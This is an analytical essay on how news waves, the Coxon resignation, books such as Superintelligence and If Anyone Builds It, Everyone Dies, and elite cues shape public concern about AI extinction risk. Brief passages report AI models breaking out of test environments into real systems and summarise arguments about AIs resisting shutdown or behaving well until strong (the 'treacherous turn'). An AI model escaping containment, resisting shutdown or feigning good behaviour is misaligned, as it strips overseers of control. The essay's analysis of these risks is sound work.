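News outlets influence which examples come easily to mind. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) studied 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 US presidential campaign. The issues that mattered most to these voters were very similar to the issues in the news they received. McCombs and Shaw argued that the media set the public's agenda, meaning that news coverage influences how important people think an issue is, even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion about it.

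A comparison made at one time and place can't show whether news coverage creates readers' interest, because editors also choose stories that already interest their readers. Later researchers were still arguing about which caused which when *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* appeared, and that article described the results up to then as mixed.

AI is an awkward case for agenda-setting theory. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp increase in news coverage of AI. If coverage alone made an issue seem important, more Americans should have started to name AI as the country's top problem, but Gallup's closest category was still at 1% in September 2026. This doesn't refute the theory, since much of the coverage was presumably about products and share prices, and AI had to compete with inflation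 and a war. But it shows that a technology can get heavy news coverage while very few people consider it a top problem.

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports 35 experiments designed to separate cause from effect, run with 48 mostly small American outlets between October 2014 and March 2016. In each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on the same subject, within a broad area such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose which week the articles would run. They then compared the number of Twitter posts about the broad area in the two weeks.

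On the first day, the articles increased discussion by 19.4%. Over the week they produced an average of 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume but only about 10% of a whole week's. That was still a large effect for about three small outlets. The increase came from more people posting, not just from the same people posting more, and opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles had taken. By the sixth day the effect on volume had nearly disappeared.

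None of the subject areas was AI. The researchers looked for well-matched weeks and usually ended up with ones in which they expected little news, so the figures may not apply to a story that is already widely covered. But the experiment is strong evidence that news can cause a short burst of public discussion, which fades quickly if nothing follows it.

People can talk about an issue without changing their minds about it. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments run with Focus Online, a large German news site, with more than 15,000 participants in total. The experiments compared the effects of true and false stories about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. The stories strongly affected what readers believed the facts to be, but had almost no effect on their political attitudes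 or the policies they wanted, at least in the short term. News coverage of AI might similarly raise awareness of a risk without changing how many people want stricter laws.

### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In seven posts, he accused both companies of racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself, and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

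Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the posts had over 115 million views the next day, and Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million the day after that. By 13 September they had 169 million, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). Two earlier resignations over safety had reached far fewer people. The published figures for one of them, Mrinank Sharma's, conflict. Lichtenberg gives about 1 million views in the first 48 hours, while The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gives more than 7 million.

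| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Main warning | Safety had come second to new products | The world was in peril from several crises | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
| Views | 6.1 million (Lichtenberg) | About 1 million in 48 hours (Lichtenberg) or over 7 million (The Deep Dive) | Over 115 million the next day (Axios), 169 million by 13 September (paddo) |

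X can count the same reader more than once, so a post may have fewer readers than views. If The Deep Dive's figure is right, Sharma's letter got about as many views as Leike's post. But Coxon's thread got more than 20 times as many as either.

The difference in wording may have mattered. Coxon named a specific catastrophe and a date. Leike's post, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical to Coxon's, complained about a company's priorities, and Sharma's letter covered several crises and the difficulty of living by one's values. Coxon's warning is easier to understand and makes a more alarming message to pass on. Blunt wording can't be the whole explanation, because Geoffrey Hinton had put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, and hundreds of experts had used the word "extinction" in 2023.

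Lichtenberg prefers to explain the gap by saying that the audience was already primed, and points to the backlash against data centres. PBS also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The break-outs seem more likely than the backlash to have prepared people for a warning about extinction, since many opponents of data centres were worried about their electricity bills.

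Sharing can turn a small difference in how receptive an audience is into a huge difference in views. Suppose that 100 people share a post, and that each person who shares it prompts an average of 0.8 others to do so. The total number of shares will be 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500. If the average rises to 0.99, the total will be 100 / (1 − 0.99) = 10,000. People's willingness to share has risen by less than a quarter, but the post gets 20 times as many shares. These numbers are invented, but they show that a moderately more receptive public could have been enough to produce 20 times as many views.

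People inside the company also supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed his account. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation. The replies made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, especially after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

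The timing allows for this explanation. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) shows that colleagues were replying by the first night, early enough to help the thread spread. But they may have replied because it was already spreading. Insiders had also agreed publicly in the employees' July letter, though there they made a policy request and did not dwell on the chance that everyone would die.

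Coxon may also have seemed more credible because he left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, so he could say that he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of the company's products. But this can't explain the first wave of sharing, because Axios revealed that he had given up the shares only after the thread had passed 115 million views.

The remaining explanation is chance. Whether a post reaches thousands of people or millions can depend on which large accounts repeat it in the first hour and what else is in the news that evening. Nobody can rerun 8 September to see how often Coxon's thread would have taken off, and three resignations are far too few to separate luck from other causes. The best test will be how many views similar warnings get in future. Several should also draw tens of millions if the audience has really changed, while most should get about as many as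 Leike's did if Coxon was mainly lucky.

For now, the most plausible explanation is that several factors combined. A more receptive public made it more likely that some warning would spread. The blunt wording and the colleagues' replies made it more likely to be this one, and luck probably determined much of how far it spread.

### What each wave left behind

Even the Coxon episode was brief. The thread gained over 115 million views by the day after he posted it, roughly 35 million the next day, and about 19 million in the three days after that. Fortune's reporter thought such warnings left people anxious and unsure what to do. Downs expected people in that state to get discouraged or push the subject away. But more people can still be interested after a burst of attention than before it.

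There is hardly any evidence on the effect of the wave of attention in 2014 and 2015, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, public warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk, and an open letter on AI safety all appeared within about a year. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't begin its surveys until December 2022, when 7% of its American participants named AI as a likely cause of extinction. Some of them may have thought of it only because ChatGPT had just come out. Few people still had in mind whatever the earlier wave had taught them eight years before. It is impossible to say whether even 7% was an increase without a survey from before 2014.

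The 2023 wave is better documented. By April 2024, after the letters and the summit, awareness had risen 8 points to 15%. The margin of error for the difference is about 5 points, so the rise was probably real. Concern in Pew's surveys also jumped in 2023 and never returned to its earlier level.

But neither series is a good measure of attention. People who learn that some experts fear extinction from AI don't forget it when coverage fades, so awareness can stay high while hardly anyone is thinking about the subject. Searches are a better sign of active interest, and they are less encouraging for campaigners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low from 2023 to August 2025, despite the open letter, the statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero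 until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports linking chatbots to suicides.

Two of these researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and the finding suits the paper's argument that campaigners should talk about nearer harms. "AI extinction" is also an unusual search phrase, and someone frightened by the news might type "is AI dangerous" instead. But if the 2023 wave had created a large group of people who kept following the issue, searches for the phrase should have shown some increase.

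Counting news stories about extinction risk alone, from 2014 to 2026, would also show whether each wave started from a higher level than the last. The studies that found a sharp rise in stories about AI can't show this, because they count product launches along with warnings, and that total can keep growing while interest in the risk declines.

Awareness was 24% in December 2025, at the start of the current wave, compared with 7% in December 2022, at the start of the 2023 wave. The current wave may not have made AI a higher priority for voters, since only 1% said in Cygnal's poll after the November election that AI had driven their vote. Coxon can't have caused the rise in awareness to 34%, because the Observatory already had that result in August, before he resigned. The Observatory's next survey will be the first in the series to include any effect of his thread.

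## What books, essays and films change

Few people finish any given long-form work, meaning a book, long essay, scenario or film that sets out a whole argument. A book about technology policy that sold 500,000 copies in the United States would be a huge success, but it would reach only about one adult in 500. If these works influence politics, most of that influence must come through people who haven't read or watched them.

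Most people learn about a book from a review, an interview or an excerpt, and pick up little beyond its main claim. Journalists and politicians need an occasion to raise a subject, and a publication date or a premiere gives them one. A complete argument also supplies terms that other people borrow and answers to the obvious objections, so someone defending the idea in a meeting doesn't have to work them out alone. A few readers change careers because of what they have read, which can take ten years to matter and wouldn't show up in an opinion poll.

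Works about AI are too recent to have been studied much, so the best evidence comes from works about pesticides, nuclear war, climate change and gas drilling. These works are all famous, which makes them a biased sample. Vasi, Walker and colleagues point out in *No Fracking Way!* (2015) that hundreds of political documentaries come out each year and that most cause little discussion or activism.

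### *Silent Spring* and the US government

In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson warned that DDT and other pesticides were poisoning wildlife and people. The book sold hundreds of thousands of copies and stayed on the bestseller list for 31 months, according to the Environment & Society Portal, an online archive of environmental history. Before it went on sale, excerpts in the New Yorker disturbed President Kennedy enough that he asked a panel of science advisers to investigate, according to the Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds*. He mentioned Carson at a press conference on 29 August 1962, about a month before the book's release.

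The panel reported in May 1963, and Carson and the press took its report as a vindication. Television had already helped her cause. The day after CBS showed a documentary about the book, Senator Abraham Ribicoff announced hearings on pollution, and Carson testified at them in June.

Stricter laws took longer. The Environmental Protection Agency didn't exist until 1970, and it stopped licensing DDT in 1972, ten years after the book. In between, an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, the Cuyahoga River caught fire in Cleveland, and the first Earth Day put politicians under heavy pressure, so it is hard to say how much Carson influenced the 1972 decision.

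Other writers had criticised pesticides before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, but hardly anyone noticed. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Power of a Book* attributes the book's success partly to Carson's prose and partly to her fame as the most popular nature writer of the 1950s. Americans had also just been through several scares about invisible poisons. Nuclear tests had spread fallout around the world, a weedkiller had contaminated cranberries before Thanksgiving in 1959, and news that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused birth defects broke just as the book was coming out. Carson drew on the fear of fallout by comparing pesticides to radiation.

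Some scholars think books get far too much credit for social movements. Meyer and Rohlinger (2012), in *Big Books and Social Movements*, argue that histories which trace a movement to one influential book leave out what governments and political organisations did. David Meyer made the same complaint in a comment on Dreier's *How Rachel Carson and Michael Harrington Changed the World*. The Society Pages, a sociology website, goes further, arguing that such books matter more to how people remember a movement than to how it acted. Montrie, in *The Myth of Silent Spring*, describes how unions, sportsmen's clubs and community groups responded to environmental problems as industry grew.

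This criticism is convincing for the environmental movement as a whole, but less so for the events of 1962 and 1963, when a president and a senator both acted with Carson's work in front of them. She very probably got the federal government to examine pesticides sooner than it otherwise would have. It is less clear whether she also recruited later activists. In one questionnaire, active environmentalists named her about three times as often as any other writer when asked who had most deeply affected their thinking. Some may have joined the movement after reading her, while others may have joined first and learned there that Carson was its founder.

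### What *The Day After* did to its viewers

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the Midwest. About 100 million people watched it, according to *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012). In *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after “The Day After”* (2018), the campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility credits the film with a major role in shaping what Americans thought about nuclear weapons.

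Researchers who measured opinion at the time found much less effect. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random telephone surveys nationwide on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. The film did not transform people's views on armaments or nuclear war. Communications to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups showed no sign of a new public campaign. Support for President Reagan rose, which was the one surprise, because many people had expected the film to damage his arms policy.

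Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll in which support for a nuclear weapons freeze was the same after the film as before. Support had little room to grow, as polls in 1982 had put it as high as eight in ten. People also interpreted the film according to what they already believed. On a television programme, a politically active family that opposed disarmament dismissed the film as propaganda, while another that favoured a freeze called it a slap in the face for the complacent.

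*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) used different questions and found larger effects. The researchers surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people were more likely to say they intended to do something about it. They were also more pessimistic about surviving a war and less confident that they could help prevent one.

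Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the public controversy had added to the film's impact. If they were right, the film affected people who never saw it. But there was other nuclear news that November, including the arrival of new American missiles in West Germany, and this kind of survey can't separate the effects of that news from those of the film and its controversy.

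The studies are compatible if the film made nuclear war seem more important without changing what people wanted the government to do. In the experiments with the German site Focus Online, news stories similarly changed what readers believed but hardly affected the policies they wanted. Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they say *The Day After* succeeded in affecting both public opinion and policy. They cite Schofield and Pavelchak, whose survey is good evidence for salience, but it measured intentions to act rather than actions, and the polls on policy showed no gain for the freeze.

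Reagan, the film's most powerful viewer, saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed", according to Mental Floss. He concluded that the country needed a deterrent and had to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Overpeck found no immediate change in his foreign policy. Reagan didn't come to support the freeze, and he went ahead with deploying missiles in Europe and pushed for faster research into missile defence. In 1987 he signed a treaty to remove the missiles in Europe, but by then four years had passed and the Soviet Union had a new leader.

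### Films that led people to act

Al Gore's documentary about climate change, *An Inconvenient Truth*, opened across the United States in June 2006. Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, tested whether it led people to buy carbon offsets, which are payments towards projects that reduce emissions, meant to make up for the buyer's own. He obtained a list of the 1,389 postal areas where the film had been in cinemas and one retailer's records of 12,902 offsets.

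Jacobsen couldn't simply compare purchases before and after the film, because offsets were becoming more popular anyway. He compared the change in places within 10 miles of a cinema showing the film with the change in places further away. Suppose that purchases near cinemas rose from 100 to 180 while those elsewhere rose from 100 to 120. The increase due to the film would be:

(180 / 100) / (120 / 100) − 1 = 0.5

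Jacobsen found that in June and July 2006, purchases of voluntary carbon offsets rose 50% in places near where *An Inconvenient Truth* was showing, relative to places farther away. By the third month the gap had returned to normal, and there was little sign that people who had bought a one-year offset because of the film bought another a year later.

The effect was smaller than the percentage suggests. The retailer sold an average of about 500 offsets a month nationwide, so a 50% increase meant a few hundred extra purchases at most. The film took about $20 million in those two months, or roughly 3 million tickets at the prices of the time. Viewers may have done other things that Jacobsen couldn't count, but the evidence for that is also weak. The Conversation's *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark* describes surveys in which people were more willing to cut their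 emissions after watching, but a follow-up a month later found little change in behaviour.

*Gasland* (2010) is a better precedent for people who want to change laws. Josh Fox's documentary is about fracking, which extracts gas by pumping water and chemicals into rock, and is best known for scenes of residents setting fire to their tap water. Vasi and colleagues followed 3,322 cities in Pennsylvania, Ohio, New York and West Virginia for almost three years. They recorded when each city had a screening within five miles, when activists held events against fracking, and when the council passed a ban or moratorium.

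Vasi and colleagues estimate that the rate of anti-fracking events was about 45% higher in the two months after a screening than it would otherwise have been, and about 19% higher over the four months after. Because the longer period includes the shorter one, most of the effect had probably gone by the third month. Activists don't choose where to hold screenings at random, and a town with keen activists would have had more protests anyway. To address this, the researchers compared cities that were alike in other respects. They still found an effect within two months, but such comparisons can't fully account for how angry a town already was.

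Cities with more anti-fracking events were more likely to pass bans. So were cities with more screenings, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the model included the events. Vasi and colleagues concluded that the film had worked through the protests and not directly. The evidence for that is weak, because the coefficient for screenings fell only from 0.63 to 0.51, just enough to lose significance. Protests therefore explain perhaps a fifth of the link between screenings and bans. The rest could be a direct effect on councillors, or screenings could have taken place where a ban was already likely.

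*Gasland* gave local groups something to organise around, as *The Day After* had done for the nuclear freeze movement, whose supporters held viewing parties, vigils and a town hall meeting. One difference is that residents angered by *Gasland* could ask their own councils to ban fracking, while viewers of *The Day After* would have had to change the defence policy of two superpowers. More than 240 cities in the region had adopted fracking bans by the time of the study.

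### The works about AI

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the oldest of the major works and the most academic. Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. People might therefore get only one chance to give it the right goal. The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, although it is difficult for readers without some background in philosophy. Specialists still use terms from it, such as the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to.

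The known readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were unusually powerful. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Early in 2015 Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. By the end of that year both men had helped found OpenAI. They might have done so without Bostrom, but they certainly knew his argument. Like Reagan, they accepted the warning and drew their own conclusion from it, which was to build AI themselves.

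Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about 165 pages long, in June 2024, two months after leaving OpenAI. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Such systems would speed up their own development and soon produce superintelligence. He wanted the US government to protect AI companies' secrets from China and expected it to eventually take charge of building superintelligence.

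Ivanka Trump recommended the essays to her followers that September. In November, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AI as capable as people. The proposal resembles Aschenbrenner's prediction, though the commissioners may not have got it from him. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund based on his forecast, and it soon managed more than a billion dollars. A warning about superintelligence can evidently persuade people to race towards it or invest in it.

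*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story of how a fictional company might automate its own research and lose control of the resulting AI. It has two endings, one in which the AI kills nearly everyone and one in which people slow down in time to keep control, though only a few of them hold it. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Even a reader this senior in government, who had clearly thought about the problem, did not commit to a pause.

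*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a simple argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, so the world must stop trying to build it. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described it as a concise book for a broad audience, about 60,000 words long. The two men run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups concerned with AI risk. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that when he was advising on grants, he asked MIRI what it could offer that newer groups couldn't, and it answered "moral clarity".

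The publisher advertises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an instant New York Times bestseller. That is weaker evidence of public interest than it sounds, because supporters worked to get the book onto the list. *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that early orders help a book become a bestseller, that American orders count most, and that orders of more than about 50 copies may count against the book. It also asks people to buy only copies that someone will read. Supporters wanted policymakers to notice the book, and a place on the list could help.

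Critics disagreed about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual, while David Shariatmadari of the Guardian thought that anyone who cared about the future had a responsibility to read it. This disagreement may not matter much for spreading the book's claim, because even readers of Marche's review learned most of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe from the title.

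The title is also useful to politicians. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held the book up at a hearing, recommended it and remarked that the title told it all. Supporters counted this as a success, and it was one, because the book gave him an occasion to raise the issue, a slogan and something to show on camera. But it didn't give him a new opinion, since he had already warned about superintelligence in a speech in 2007. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book before publication.

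Campaigners also used the book to find recruits. MIRI published discussion questions in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) and offered to help reading groups, possibly with free copies. The Center for AI Safety uses its page *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* to invite the book's readers to sign up for its newsletter. This resembles what activists did with *Gasland*. Recruiting readers is probably more useful than sales alone, because campaigners can later ask people who join a group to do something.

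*The AI Doc* (2026), directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, reached American cinemas in March. Roher, who was about to become a father, asks what sort of world his child will live in. He interviews people who expect catastrophe, people who expect great benefits and the heads of several AI companies. He ends up neither hopeless nor reassured, and the film encourages viewers to get involved. Because it opened in cinemas, researchers could repeat Jacobsen's test by comparing calls to Congress or donations from places near a screening with those from places further away.

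### The Harvard book talk

The most direct evidence on how people respond to one of these works comes from a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after the talk. Soares summarised the book for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

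About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
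| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The total includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. The median makes the change look larger than it was. Kestin and Soares scored each range at its midpoint, so the smallest possible rise in the median was from 50% to 70%, and it took only a few people near the middle changing their answers to move it. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people gave the same answer both times.

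The result for newcomers is stronger, although there were only 15 of them. Nine changed their answers, and all nine moved up. If moves up and down were equally likely, the chance of that would be 1 in 512. Only two experts changed their answers, both moving down, which would have a 1 in 4 chance under the same assumption. So the talk probably raised the newcomers' estimates, but there is no good evidence that it lowered the experts'.

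There was no control group, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from the argument. People who have just heard a speaker say that AI will probably kill them may give a higher number out of politeness, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they weren't convinced, the results are too favourable. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk, when an hour with a specialist might have made some people feel they had known less than they thought. Soares was also the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study.

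The audience was also very different from the general public, and people who go to a lecture with "everyone dies" in the title are perhaps the easiest to persuade. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI researchers who answered a similar question about the probability of extinction in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

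Nobody surveyed the audience again, so the change in their answers may have faded within months. The effect of *An Inconvenient Truth* on purchases of carbon offsets had disappeared by the third month, and *Gasland* screenings had little effect on protests after about four months.

### Do these works cause waves or ride on them?

*Gasland* is the clearest case of a work that created attention. Internet searches for the film peaked in June 2010, when the television channel HBO showed it, and again in February 2011, around the Oscars. Searches for "fracking" rose at the same times, and more than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking in June 2010 also mentioned the film. The timing suggests that the film caused the increases, since an accident at a well would be unlikely to coincide with HBO's schedule. Drilling was also expanding quickly, which probably explains more of the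 long rise in attention that followed than the film does.

*The Day After* was broadcast more than a year after hundreds of thousands of people marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982. Overpeck concludes that the debate shaped the film's reception more than the film shaped the debate. *Silent Spring* depended on earlier scares, but it also turned a general fear of contamination into a dispute about particular chemicals.

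Of the AI works, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the most likely to have caused a wave of attention. It came out in July 2014, when there was no product like ChatGPT to frighten people, and Musk named it in a warning that August. But Stephen Hawking and three other scientists had already drawn attention to the danger with a newspaper article in May. The 2023 wave followed the release of ChatGPT and was not set off by a book. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon reached a far larger audience than any of these authors with only seven posts.

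*AI 2027* got a good deal of press, but searches for "AI extinction" stayed low through the four months after it appeared. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that such media attention doesn't automatically lead people to act. They blame the subject, since they think most people avoid messages about their own death. Their data end before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out.

Polls can't settle the question for that book either. If 1% of American adults, more than 2.5 million people, read it and all of them then named AI as a likely cause of extinction for the first time, awareness would rise by one percentage point, far too little for the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys to detect. Awareness did rise in those surveys between April 2024 and December 2025, but the book had been out for only three months of that period. If it contributed much, it must have done so through interviews,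 reviews and people repeating the title.

On this evidence, a long-form work can cause a short burst of attention, and occasionally a lasting change where a government or an organised group is ready to use it. It is much less likely to start a wave of attention on its own. Its content may matter more once a wave has started for other reasons, because people then use whatever explanations already exist. In 2023, reporters who wanted to know why anyone feared extinction could find an argument that Bostrom had worked out nine years earlier.

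Of the effects that books, essays and films have, recruitment to the field depends least on waves of public attention. A student who read *Superintelligence* at 20, when it came out in 2014, was 29 when reporters went looking for experts in 2023. A survey could ask safety researchers what first drew them to the field, though some might name Bostrom because his book is the one people remember best, as some environmentalists may have named Rachel Carson.

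## How experts and politicians take up an idea

People who hear an argument like Bostrom's second-hand, perhaps from a columnist, a colleague or Elon Musk, judge it partly by who else believes it. They rely on elite cues, signals from trusted experts, politicians or commentators about what to think of an issue.

### From specialists to the public

The two-step flow is the oldest account of how ideas spread this way. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly during the 1940 presidential campaign, expecting to see radio and newspapers change their votes. Few switched sides, and the voters mentioned political conversations more often than anything they had read or heard on the radio. Lazarsfeld suggested that ideas move from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely, and from them to everyone else.

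In *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld looked for opinion leaders among about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. Most were friends, relatives and neighbours of the people they influenced, and women often consulted one person about films and another about politics. On AI, a family's opinion leader may be a cousin who writes software. Later researchers found that most people get big news directly from the media, so conversations probably matter more for judging news than for hearing it.

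The political scientist John Zaller gave a more exact account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his receive-accept-sample model, a person first has to receive a message, which is more likely if she pays attention to politics. She then accepts or rejects it. Attentive people are better at rejecting messages that clash with their existing views, because they know enough to notice the clash. The two steps multiply:

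chance of changing her mind = chance of receiving × chance of accepting

Suppose experts warn that AI could cause extinction, and the audience consists of people who generally trust technology companies. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Attention to politics | Receive the warning | Accept it if they receive it | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Middle | 60% | 60% | 36% |
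| High | 90% | 20% | 18% |

The people in the middle change their views most, because they follow the news enough to hear the warning but not enough to know a reason to reject it. If nobody had yet given people such a reason, the most attentive would change their views most. For example, if 60% of those who heard the warning accepted it at every level of attention, the shares persuaded would be 12%, 36% and 54%, from least to most attentive.

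The last part of Zaller's model concerns how people answer surveys. He thought that most people have a mixture of considerations rather than a settled opinion, and that they answer from whichever come to mind. Suppose a woman remembers seven reassuring things about AI and three alarming ones. If she answers from one of them at random, she will sound worried 30% of the time. If a week of bad news adds five more alarming ones without changing what she already believed, that rises to 8 in 15, or 53%.

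Nobody seems to have fitted Zaller's model to opinion about AI. *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (King's College London, 2026) describes the closest evidence on acceptance, an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv. More than 1,500 workers took orders from either a human manager or an algorithm. Working for the algorithm affected their job satisfaction, but not their views on using AI in policing, welfare or education. Expert commentary did change those views days later, even when it contradicted what people had believed.

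Margalit and Raviv gave participants the commentary directly, so their experiment shows that people accept expert cues about AI, but not how many would come across one outside the experiment. The commentary dealt with issues such as accuracy and racial bias, and people may be less willing to believe experts about extinction.

### Views that people keep to themselves

Experts and politicians also take cues from one another, and they may misjudge what their colleagues think. When a group shares this kind of mistake, it is called pluralistic ignorance. For example, 66% to 80% of Americans support major climate policies, but Americans on average guess that only about 40% do. People who think their view is rare may keep quiet, which makes it look even rarer.

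Timur Kuran, who later developed the idea of availability cascades with Cass Sunstein, used the term "preference falsification" in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. His best-known case was communist Eastern Europe, where governments that had looked secure fell within months in 1989 once people saw how many others opposed them. Visible agreement corrects people's mistaken beliefs about what others think and makes it safer to speak. Insiders are likely to have the most influence here, because an outsider can't show an employee that her colleagues agree with her.

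Some AI employees have signed open letters partly to show one another where they stand. In early 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter about military uses of AI, accusing the US government of trying to divide the companies. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development. He thought it would help establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it.

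It is much less clear how many people in AI or politics are hiding their views. To measure this, researchers would have to ask lawmakers or AI employees what they think about extinction risk and what they believe their colleagues think. No such survey seems to exist.

The evidence on how politicians take up the idea of AI risk is only anecdotal. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak frankly. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that this could start within three years. Soares also writes that some members of Congress praised his book in private but wouldn't endorse it publicly.

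This is what preference falsification would look like, but a politician at dinner with people who fear superintelligence is also under social pressure to exaggerate his own fear. Kuran's theory covers that case too, so private remarks aren't necessarily more sincere than public ones.

### Five collective statements

A collective statement can show people that a view is more common, or more respectable, than they had thought. Five such statements have mattered most for AI risk. The Future of Life Institute organised three of them, in 2015, March 2023 and October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety organised one in May 2023.

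| Date | Who signed | What they called for |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Thousands of AI researchers and others, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial |
| March 2023 | Over 30,000 people, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems |
| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
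| October 2025 | Scientists, former officials and public figures, including Steve Bannon on the right and Susan Rice on the left | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| July 2026 | Over 1,100 employees of AI companies | US support for an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development |

The 2015 letter presented safety as a research problem, which probably made it easier for AI researchers to work on the subject without seeming to believe in killer robots. It did not mention extinction. The signatories of the March 2023 letter went further and asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*). No leading company paused, but the call for a pause gave newspapers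 and legislators a specific demand to discuss.

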